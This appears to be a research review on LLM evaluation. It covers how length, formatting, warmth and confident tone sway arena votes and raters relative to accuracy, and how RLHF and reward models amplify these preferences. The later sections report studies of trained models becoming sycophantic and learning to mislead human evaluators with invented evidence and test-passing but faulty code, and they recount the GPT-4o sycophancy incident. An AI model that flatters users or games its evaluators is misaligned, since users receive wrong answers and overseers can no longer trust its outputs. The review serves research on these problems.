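None of these studies measured whether the answers were true, so they can't compare the effect of accuracy with that of presentation. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) made this comparison in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 128,317 English-language votes that LMArena collected in 2024 and 2025. They had an AI model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10 and told it to ignore style, length and tone. An answer scored 10 if every checkable claim was correct, 6 or 7 if it had a minor error or an unsupported claim, and 0 or 1 if it was fundamentally wrong, was invented or failed to address a factual question.

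One answer that scored 5 said that China's college entrance exam takes place on the last weekend of June, then gave dates of 7 and 8 June for two recent years. For poems and other prompts with nothing to check, the judge scored consistency and whether the answer followed instructions.

When two answers had different accuracy scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. To separate accuracy from everything else, Fradkin and colleagues gave each answer a value to the voter:

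*V* = model's score + style terms − *w* × *L*(*s*)

The style terms cover 13 features, including length, tables, emoji and links. *L*(*s*) is the cost of an accuracy score of *s* instead of 10, and *w* is how much a particular user cares about accuracy, with an average of 1. The chance that the user picks A is

P(A) = exp(*V*ₐ) / (exp(*V*ₐ) + exp(*V*ᵦ) + exp(*V*₀))

where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the values of the two answers and *V*₀ is the value of voting that both are bad, which happened in 15% of contests. Among users who don't reject both, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with values in place of scores.

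The regression estimated how much each point of accuracy adds to an answer's appeal, constrained so that a lower score could never make an answer more attractive. The table shows how often a user with average tastes would choose an answer that has one advantage over an otherwise identical answer.

| Advantage | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
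| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 51% |

Fradkin and colleagues call accuracy the most valued attribute of an answer, and for serious errors this is clearly right. A user with average tastes almost never picks an answer that scores 0 for accuracy. For small errors, length matters about as much as accuracy. An answer that scores 7 beats a perfect one about 52% of the time if it is one standard deviation longer, which means roughly three times as long. With the same extra length, an answer that scores 4 wins only 41% of the time.

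Accuracy may also affect votes largely through failures that anyone can see, such as an answer that ignores the question. Answers lose few votes for subtle errors, which fits the earlier finding that raters miss many of them, especially when the tone is confident. If newer models rarely make gross errors, more votes will be between answers with small errors, and extra length can decide those.

These figures depend on the judge. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the answers from 1,400 contests. After weighting, the two judges put 81% of answers in the same band of low, middle or high accuracy, but Opus agreed with only 46% of GLM's middle ratings. Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, while mistaking polish for accuracy would make it look more important. Disagreements between the judges had no clear relationship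 with length, tables or emoji, which is reassuring, but both are AI models and may share a bias. Having human fact-checkers score a sample of the answers would be a better test.

### Do 16% of users ignore accuracy?

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. The figure comes from their model rather than a direct count of such users. They assume that weights on accuracy follow a bell curve, and they set negative weights to zero because it is hard to believe that anyone wants errors. The 16% is the share of the curve that was below zero before that change.

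The results change with the model's assumptions. Without the restriction, the model fits the votes about equally well, and 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fits better than either: 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If this version is closer to the truth, a small group of careful voters accounts for most of the apparent preference for accuracy.

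The model treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so its result could reflect either a distinct group of users who ignore accuracy or ordinary people who ignore it in about one vote in six, perhaps because they asked for a joke or couldn't tell which answer was right. The votes also don't show whether someone missed an error or didn't care about it. Accuracy mattered less for prompts where the winning answers tended to be long and full of lists and tables. There, an answer scoring 10 beat one scoring 7 about 54% of the time instead of 57%.

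Tastes in formatting vary so much that the averages are misleading. Tables and emoji each help an answer slightly on average, but 42% of users would prefer the answer without a table, and 46% dislike emoji. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers. Links have almost no effect on average, yet opinions about them vary more than about any other feature. The small average effects of tables and emoji mostly reflect strong tastes that cancel out, and an adjustment that uses a single weight for everyone, as style control does, can't represent those tastes.

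### Bias, or part of a good answer?

Style control removes a bias if formatting sways people regardless of content, but it also penalises models for any headings and bold text that make an answer easier to use. Formatting can have both effects in the same answer. In the invented example about thawing chicken, Answer B gives wrong advice, but its bold headings help the reader find that advice quickly.

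Several results suggest that voters respond to more than appearance. Among the French votes, extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning when the answers were short but only 6% when they were already long, as one would expect if voters wanted complete answers. In Search Arena, length had less than half its usual weight when users asked for a single fact. Code blocks seemed to help with programming requests and hurt with writing tasks, and bold text showed no clear benefit in translations, where it has little use. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple, unvalidated keyword rules, so the results for different tasks are only suggestive.

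The irrelevant citations are the best evidence for bias, because a citation that doesn't support its claim doesn't help the reader verify it. Bias would also explain why bold text mattered less in longer conversations, though several other explanations are possible.

One way to choose between the two readings is to compare the rankings with tests that don't use votes. If style control removes a bias unrelated to ability, the adjusted ranking should agree better with capability benchmarks, but it agreed less well. Across 38 models, the French ranking's correlation with Epoch AI's capability index was 0.717 unadjusted, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks the team tried.

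All seven drops are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that style control makes rankings worse. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that style control moved furthest on the live site. Capability benchmarks mostly test hard problems in science, mathematics and programming, so a ranking could become a better guide to clear and truthful everyday answers without agreeing more closely with the benchmarks.

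A style-controlled ranking shouldn't be taken as the models' true order with the effects of presentation removed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and explaining what the adjustment takes out. This is sensible because readers can at least see from a large gap between a model's two ranks that its position depends on how presentation is treated.

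### Why votes aren't enough

More votes of the same kind would make these estimates more precise, but wouldn't show what causes the effects. A model may use more bold text when an answer contains more information, or write longer answers on subjects where it is more accurate. Regression can't fully correct for these differences in content if nobody measured them.

An experiment can measure how much formatting alone sways votes. Software can remove the bold text and headings from a finished answer without changing a word, so an arena could show the plain version to a random half of its users and compare the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in September 2026. Length is harder to test because cutting an answer usually removes information, as with Wu and Aji's half-length answers,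 which had less room for detail.

When LMArena launched Search Arena, it randomly showed citations either in each company's own format or in a standard one. It reported a weight of 0.044 for the standard format, which means about a 51% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the look of a citation matters much less than its presence, but it is weak evidence about the effect of bold text or headings.

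People who prefer the formatted version of an identical text may be swayed by its appearance or find it easier to understand. Votes alone can't show which, so researchers would also have to test what readers learned from each version. A real benefit is plausible, since Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. The same experiment could include answers with planted errors, which would measure the effects of formatting and accuracy on one scale without an AI judge.

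It should also record who is voting. The French data have no user identifiers, and LMArena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting. Researchers therefore can't tell whether people who like tables today will still like them next week, or whether those people have anything else in common.

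## Are some groups of raters swayed more by presentation than others?

Raters with more education or expertise seem less likely to choose a long or polished answer that is wrong, probably because they notice more errors. They still seem to value presentation about as much as other raters do. It is far less clear whether polish misleads people from some countries, language groups or age groups more than others.

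### Taste and susceptibility

Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer about thawing chicken with a wrong one that has bold headings and a confident tone. Group 1 picks the wrong answer 40% of the time and Group 2 picks it 20% of the time. We can't tell from the votes alone whether presentation misled Group 1 twice as often.

Assume that raters who notice the error always reject the answer, and that raters who miss it go by taste. The share of a group that chooses the wrong answer is then the share that misses the error, multiplied by the share that prefers polish when both answers seem correct. In this invented case, the groups differ only in taste:

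| | Prefer polish when both answers seem correct | Miss the error in the polished answer | Choose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Here they have the same taste, but Group 1 misses the error twice as often:

| | Prefer polish when both answers seem correct | Miss the error in the polished answer | Choose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
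| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The votes are identical in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, a researcher has to include pairs in which both answers are correct or ask raters whether they noticed an error.

Even then, Group 2 might know more about food safety and catch the mistake in any format. A group's susceptibility to presentation is how much polish raises its chance of missing an error. To measure that, researchers also need to show both groups the wrong answer in plain text.

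### Taste for a human-like tone

Raters' preferences about human-like tone don't seem to vary much between groups. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured this tone by using GPT-2, an old language model, to estimate how much more likely a text was to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said". Across five preference datasets, people tended to choose the less human-like answer. In a follow-up study, some participants disliked a chatbot that apologised as if it had feelings, and others found the friendlier answers wordy.

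In PRISM, the dataset from Kirk and colleagues, the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like on this measure. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with AI models. This doesn't prove that the groups have the same taste, and the list doesn't include country, where research on politeness suggests there would be differences. It also doesn't show whether some groups are swayed more by presentation, because the analysis didn't include whether the answers were true. The differences between age groups in HUMAINE have the same limitation.

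### Experts and lay raters

Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors provides the clearest comparison. Their ratings imply the following chances of winning:

| Answer that wins | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer, against a correct one half as long | 67% | 68% |
| A correct answer, against one of the same length with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| A long answer with major errors, against a short correct one | 58% | 31% |

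Crowdworkers and graduates liked length about equally, but the graduates penalised major errors far more. Given a long wrong answer and a short correct one, the crowdworkers tended to prefer the long one and the graduates the short one. There were only 20 graduates, and they may have penalised errors more because they read more carefully, not because they knew more. The ratings also don't show whether extra length made errors harder to notice for one group than for the other.

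A small Chinese study shows a similar pattern. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three doctors and three patients to compare ChatGPT's and specialists' answers about inflammatory bowel disease without knowing who had written them. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The doctors rated the specialists' answers as more accurate, while the patients slightly favoured ChatGPT's. With only three people in each group, the difference could easily reflect individual opinions.

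Lay people also had trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded answers from GPT-3 for accuracy. Lay participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. The low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so accepting one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers didn't vary presentation, so the results don't show that polish caused the participants' poor sensitivity to errors.

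Experts respond to presentation too. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,571 votes by 357 clinicians on a ranking site for medical questions. Bold text and lists were significantly related to the clinicians' choices, while length had no clear effect once the analysis included formatting. The clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 votes. About a third of those reasons mentioned depth or detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Nobody checked whether the winning answers were correct, so the clinicians may have liked bold text but still rejected most of the errors.

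Labels can influence experts too. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than doctors' answers. When different physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, the accuracy ratings for AI's and doctors' answers did not differ significantly.

Lay raters' scores can differ from experts' for reasons other than polish. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed the scores that three experts and five crowdworkers had given 1,600 news summaries. The two panels' average scores had almost no correlation (0.07 at most), even on whether a summary matched the facts in the article. The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well and scored longer summaries hardly any higher, so they were neither scoring at random nor rewarding length. Some of the gap may have arisen because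 only the experts had a second round, in which they could see each other's scores.

Lay raters may also perceive tone differently from experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts judged some replies to people in distress to be dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A test of whether a warm tone keeps raters from noticing errors therefore has to check that both lay raters and experts find the warm version warm.

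Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, though. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with postgraduate degrees to rank long research reports. The raters spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports but reached only 55% agreement.

### Who agrees with a friendly chatbot when it is wrong?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came close to testing presentation, truth and personal characteristics together. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that suggested the wrong answer to three of them. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others saw the same answers rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web.

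The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Warmth raised agreement with correct answers by nearly as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more willing to agree whether or not the answer is right.

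When the chatbot was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots found the right answer more often, and those who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept the wrong one. But Yazan and colleagues estimated a single effect of warmth for all participants, without testing whether it was larger for people who knew less about chatbots. They also left age and education out of the analysis. They measured trust after the task, so participants' experience with the chatbot could have influenced how much trust they reported.

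Checking seemed to be a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no clear effect on whether they checked. If raters behave similarly, their checking habits may predict who misses errors better than their nationality or age does.

Other studies also suggest that experience with AI matters, but they measure trust instead of errors. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that warnings about AI health information reduced trust more among people who knew less about AI. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a public survey, found that regular chatbot use predicted trust in chatbots' information much more strongly than age did, though older people were somewhat more trusting on elections, law and health. A person can trust chatbots for good reasons, so these results don't show that older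 people or regular users miss more mistakes.

In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) measured how accurately people judged a claim's truth after reading AI-written arguments for and against it. Young participants were more accurate than old ones, men more than women, and urban participants more than rural ones. However, only two people represented each group, so one careful reader could have produced any one of these differences.

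### Directness, politeness and hedging

Research on communication gives some reason to expect cultural differences. The anthropologist Edward Hall contrasted "low-context" communication, in which people state their meaning explicitly, with "high-context" communication, in which listeners infer more from the situation. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, a hedge like "I think" can soften a statement even when the speaker is certain. A rater who expects directness might take the hedge as a sign of ignorance and reject a correct answer, while one who takes it as good manners might accept a wrong answer.

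Linguists have also compared how often people hedge in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou review this work in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. English and French speakers mostly use moderate phrases like "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers routinely use weaker ones like "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. Listeners should learn less from wording that people use routinely. On this reasoning, readers should discount hedges in Japanese and confident phrases in German.

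Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilinguals for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese to test how people respond to AI answers. The participants did Zhou and colleagues' geography task, which shows only the beginning of each AI answer, with 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language.

| Language | Relied on answers with confident wording |
|---|---|
| English (average of all three groups) | 66% |
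| French | 55% |
| German | 62% |
| Japanese | 79% |

The results partly fit the prediction. German–English bilinguals relied less on confident wording in German than in English. In Japanese, participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers than in English. They were also more willing to rely on confident ones, perhaps because confident wording is less common in Japanese and so stands out. The lower figure for French is harder to explain, since French and English speakers hedge in similar ways.

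These figures describe how people respond to a language. The same people answered differently in Japanese and in English, so a fixed Japanese attitude to confidence can't explain the difference. An average for Japan also doesn't show whether a rater in Tokyo who judges English answers would treat hedges much as other English readers do.

If raters generally relied much more on tone in a second language, people whose second language is English should rely on confident wording more in English than in their first language. The experiment's Japanese results suggest the opposite, assuming English was the second language for most of that group. But all the participants reported advanced language skills and had no full answer to read, so someone with weaker English and five minutes to judge an essay might behave very differently.

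None of this shows who misses more errors, because participants never saw whether an answer was right.

### Why the existing data can't settle it

Researchers have mostly studied raters' backgrounds, the presentation of answers and their accuracy separately. HUMAINE recorded participants' backgrounds but did not plant errors in the answers. Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive the answers were, but only for native English speakers. Zhou and colleagues warn that people from other cultures might respond to confident wording differently from the Americans they recruited.

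Neither the French votes from Compar:IA nor the LMArena votes that Fradkin and colleagues used can show whether older or less educated people respond more to bold text, because neither dataset records who voted. A larger weight for bold text in the French data than in LMArena's also wouldn't mean that French people care more about it. The two sites had different models and questions, the regressions adjusted for different things, and one standard deviation of bold text is a different amount on each site.

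Few datasets allow even the simpler comparison between two panels of raters. Narayanan audited 13 datasets that researchers use to validate AI judges and found only one that supported it for individual texts. Of the rest, some had a single pool of raters, and others had merged everyone's scores or published too few ratings per text.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A factorial experiment varies several things independently and tests every combination. Here, researchers would write four answers to each question: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. The two wrong versions would contain the same error. Raters from each group would see randomly chosen pairs, pick the better answer, and then mark any errors they noticed. Their choices between two correct answers would show how much each group prefers polish, and the errors they marked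 would show whether polish makes them more likely to miss mistakes.

For the wrong answers, the analysis would be

log-odds of missing the error = *α* + *β* × polish + *γ* × group + *δ* × polish × group

Polish is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one, and group is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. *β* is the effect of polish on group 0. *γ* shows whether group 1 misses more errors than group 0 even in plain text, as lay raters might compared with experts. *δ* is the extra effect of polish on group 1, and it is zero if polish misleads both groups equally.

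Native speakers would have to write the polished version in each language, because tone doesn't translate reliably. The researchers would also need to measure raters' subject knowledge, trust in chatbots and fact-checking habits. Otherwise, they might attribute a difference to culture when it arose because one group had used chatbots more.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose polish raises the share of missed errors from 40% to 50% in one group and from 40% to 60% in the other. An 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference between the two increases would require about 760 judgements for each combination of group and presentation. That is roughly 3,000 judgements of wrong answers in total, and more if each rater contributed several. Yazan and colleagues had 597. With their participants split into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only a difference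 of about 23 points.

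## Do raters' habits carry over into the trained model?

Raters' habits carry over into the trained model, and training can turn a slight preference into something the model does almost every time. Reward models exaggerate some of the raters' preferences and acquire others that the raters don't share. Some gaps that people blame on raters come mostly from earlier stages of training.

### How training enlarges a small preference

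Suppose raters see a plain and a formatted version of the same answer and choose the formatted one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Training then moves the chat model towards high-scoring answers, while the penalty for drifting from its starting point holds it back. The best possible compromise is a model in which

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

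where β is the weight of the penalty and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the penalty β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by exp(2), or 7.4. A model that formatted half its answers will then format about 88% of them. The table shows the result for other penalties and starting points.

| β | Model that formatted 50% of answers | Model that formatted 10% | Model that formatted 1% |
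|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

If β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the trained model chooses each answer exactly as often as the raters do. Lower values of β exaggerate the raters' preference, and researchers usually choose values of about 0.1 or less. The formula describes the result of perfect training, though, and real training usually stops short of it.

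Training amplifies good preferences in the same way. If raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 60. Amplification does harm when raters favour the wrong answer. If 55% of them prefer Answer B about thawing chicken, a model that used to give each answer half the time will recommend thawing it on the kitchen counter 88% of the time.

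Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They show that the effect of training depends on the differences in score between answers as well as on which kind of answer wins more comparisons. In an invented example, nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0.20 higher than a correction, and the tenth is so fawning that it scores 2.94 lower, so raters would reject it 95% of the time. The agreeing answers score lower on average than the correction, so very gentle training makes the model slightly more willing to correct the user. With β at 0.1, training almost eliminates the fawning answer and favours the other nine, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 87%.

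Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement received the higher average score on 30–40% of these prompts. When the researchers then sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the kept answers agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. Optimisation can therefore make a model more honest where the reward model scores corrections higher. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the score gaps may differ for answers written without such instructions.

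### How a slight preference for length became a strong one

The 55% example is close to a real case. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied 19,600 comparisons from WebGPT, an early OpenAI project on answering questions at length. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model trained on those choices learned a much stronger link, with an average correlation of 0.72 between score and length among answers to the same question. Training a small Llama model on these scores increased the average length of its answers from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

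Apart from length, the answers barely improved by the reward model's own measure. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 98% of the gain in score disappeared. When they repeated the experiment, 47% of the gain disappeared with Stack Exchange upvotes and 73% with AI-generated labels. They also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a rule that scored answers only by length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when training used the full reward model. The judges may themselves favor longer answers, so this comparison is weak evidence of what people would choose.

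The reward model relied on length because most of the raters' choices were hard to predict. It got only 61.5% of unfamiliar pairs right, and on most of its training pairs it barely favoured either answer. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes came from doing so. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This eliminated the correlation with length in the WebGPT data, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. In the AI-labelled data, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after the same balancing. They conclude that reward models are the main source of the bias. Raters' choices tilted the model towards longer answers, but don't fully explain how strong the bias became.

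### How little data it takes to teach a taste for lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how easily a reward model learns to favour formatting. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, always labelling the formatted version as better. Without the added pairs, the reward model favoured lists 51% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, it favoured them 77.5% of the time. For bold text, the same proportion raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

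Real raters are less consistent than these planted labels, but the result suggests that a small team of raters who strongly prefer lists could affect a model more than their share of the data would imply.

Many of the raters behind open models are AI models. Zhang and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 both tended to choose longer answers and those with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, which people did not. On pairs that differed only in bold text, GPT-4 chose the bold version 89.5% of the time. A developer who trains a model on GPT-4's labels may therefore teach it habits that human raters did not favour.

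The training method also affects how much formatting the model uses. Training once on 60,000 comparisons led to about as much formatting as training once on 20,000. But when the chat model kept writing new answers and learning from their scores, formatting increased with each round. Adding bold text is an easier way for the model to raise its scores than improving the content, so it soon learns to do it.

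Deleting every comparison that contained formatting was a poor remedy because it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and formatting. When they left out the formatting score, the model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

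### Which tastes do people and reward models share?

A reward model that favors lists may simply have learned what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing human and model preferences. GPT-4o rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority's choice. Four reward models and three AI judges then judged the same pairs.

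The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Taking the majority of three raters exaggerates the size of the human preference but doesn't change its direction. If each rater chooses the list 75% of the time, for example, the majority will choose it 84% of the time. The models' training data also favored lists. When only one of two answers had a list, that answer was marked as better 65.5% of the time.

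For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, because the models favoured both features much more than people did. In the training data, the answer with more jargon won only 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36).

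People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but the AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with these judges would have made flattery worse.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual examples. For instance, they took training pairs in which neither answer contained unnecessary jargon and used GPT-4o to add some to the losing answer. They kept the other answer labeled as better, so the reward models trained on many pairs in which the answer with jargon lost. After this extra training, the average rate of conflict with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Scores on a general benchmark of reward models hardly changed.

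The correction made the models slightly worse where they had been close to human preferences. Their disagreement with human choices rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. This method trains a reward model to penalize a feature everywhere, including in answers where people find it useful. A developer should first check what people prefer and correct only the part of the model's preference that exceeds theirs.

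### What models bring from earlier training

A reward model normally starts out as a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of its preferences come from this earlier training. They gave ten leading reward models questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score a large vocabulary of possible replies. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

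Differences between raters can't explain this result, because it appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. It also appeared in the original language models. One-word replies are very different from ordinary chatbot answers, so it isn't clear how much this would affect a conversation. But it does mean that two companies could hire the same raters and still end up with models that have different values.

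Chat models also learn to imitate good example answers before they learn from comparisons, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models at different stages of training, which let them estimate what each stage changed.

In the first test, models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and had to guess the secret word from the players' hints. Before any tuning, the models succeeded about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. After tuning, the gap between dialects was as wide as 17.1 percentage points. Most of the gap came from training on example answers, which in one Mistral model raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Training on comparisons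 had a much smaller effect, although in one model it significantly improved accuracy only for American English.

The original models were so bad at the game that a gap between dialects could hardly have appeared, so tuning may have revealed an existing weakness instead of creating one. Human raters also had little to do with the tuning, since three of the four finished chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, used human feedback, but Meta hadn't released the version from before that stage. This makes it harder still to blame raters for the bias against African American Language that Mire and colleagues found in reward models.

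The effect on other languages was mostly good. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never got significantly worse. On a second test, finding answers in a passage, two of the chat models improved in most languages, another got significantly worse in six, and all four got worse in Bengali. The example answers again seem to be the reason. Tülu, one of the models that improved, was meant to be an English chatbot, but about 13% of its example answers were in other languages, with only 71 in Bengali.

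Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. All the tuned models moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans before tuning and 3.5 points closer to Americans afterward. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly. The shift toward American opinion could reflect raters' views, the example answers or both. Ali and colleagues provide more direct evidence that raters' backgrounds matter. They trained copies of the same model on different groups' ratings, and the copies differed by a few points.

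A bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the chat model. The reward model for a chatbot called Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the finished chatbot's rankings stayed close to those of the Mistral model it came from. Ryan and colleagues suggest that few training prompts asked for opinions about countries, so training had little opportunity to change the chatbot's rankings. Length and formatting are different because the model can vary them in response to any prompt.

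### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A model might also learn to hide its mistakes from raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

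The researchers compared small models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were barely more accurate, but evaluators judged their answers correct 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
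| Questions about a passage | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence, such as economic statistics, was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

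In the programming experiment, the researchers noticed that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest, without using a reward model. This reward agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. The result shows what happens when a model learns from a check as shallow as theirs, but those evaluators didn't train the model.

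Wen and colleagues also ran the training with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy then improved, and the model's remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning by itself. Time pressure on the original raters can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose judgements produced the first row of the table had no time limit. The evaluators had only three minutes, and few people can read a passage that long in that time. They might have caught more of the errors with more time, which many paid raters don't have.

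### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a public product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

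Weakening the main training signal can make flattering answers much more common even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.30 and user feedback raises it by 0.20. With β at 0.1, the formula lowers the share of flattering answers from 50% to 27%. If the developer halves the weight of the main signal, the net change in score goes from −0.10 to +0.05, and the share rises to 62%. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

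The signal OpenAI blames came from users reacting to their own conversations, not from paid raters comparing answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they are more likely to believe any mistake the prompt contains. They haven't tested this, but it fits the GPT-4o case and the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena voters. OpenAI's explanation is also incomplete. The company mentions changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors, and it has released no experiment that removes only the user feedback.

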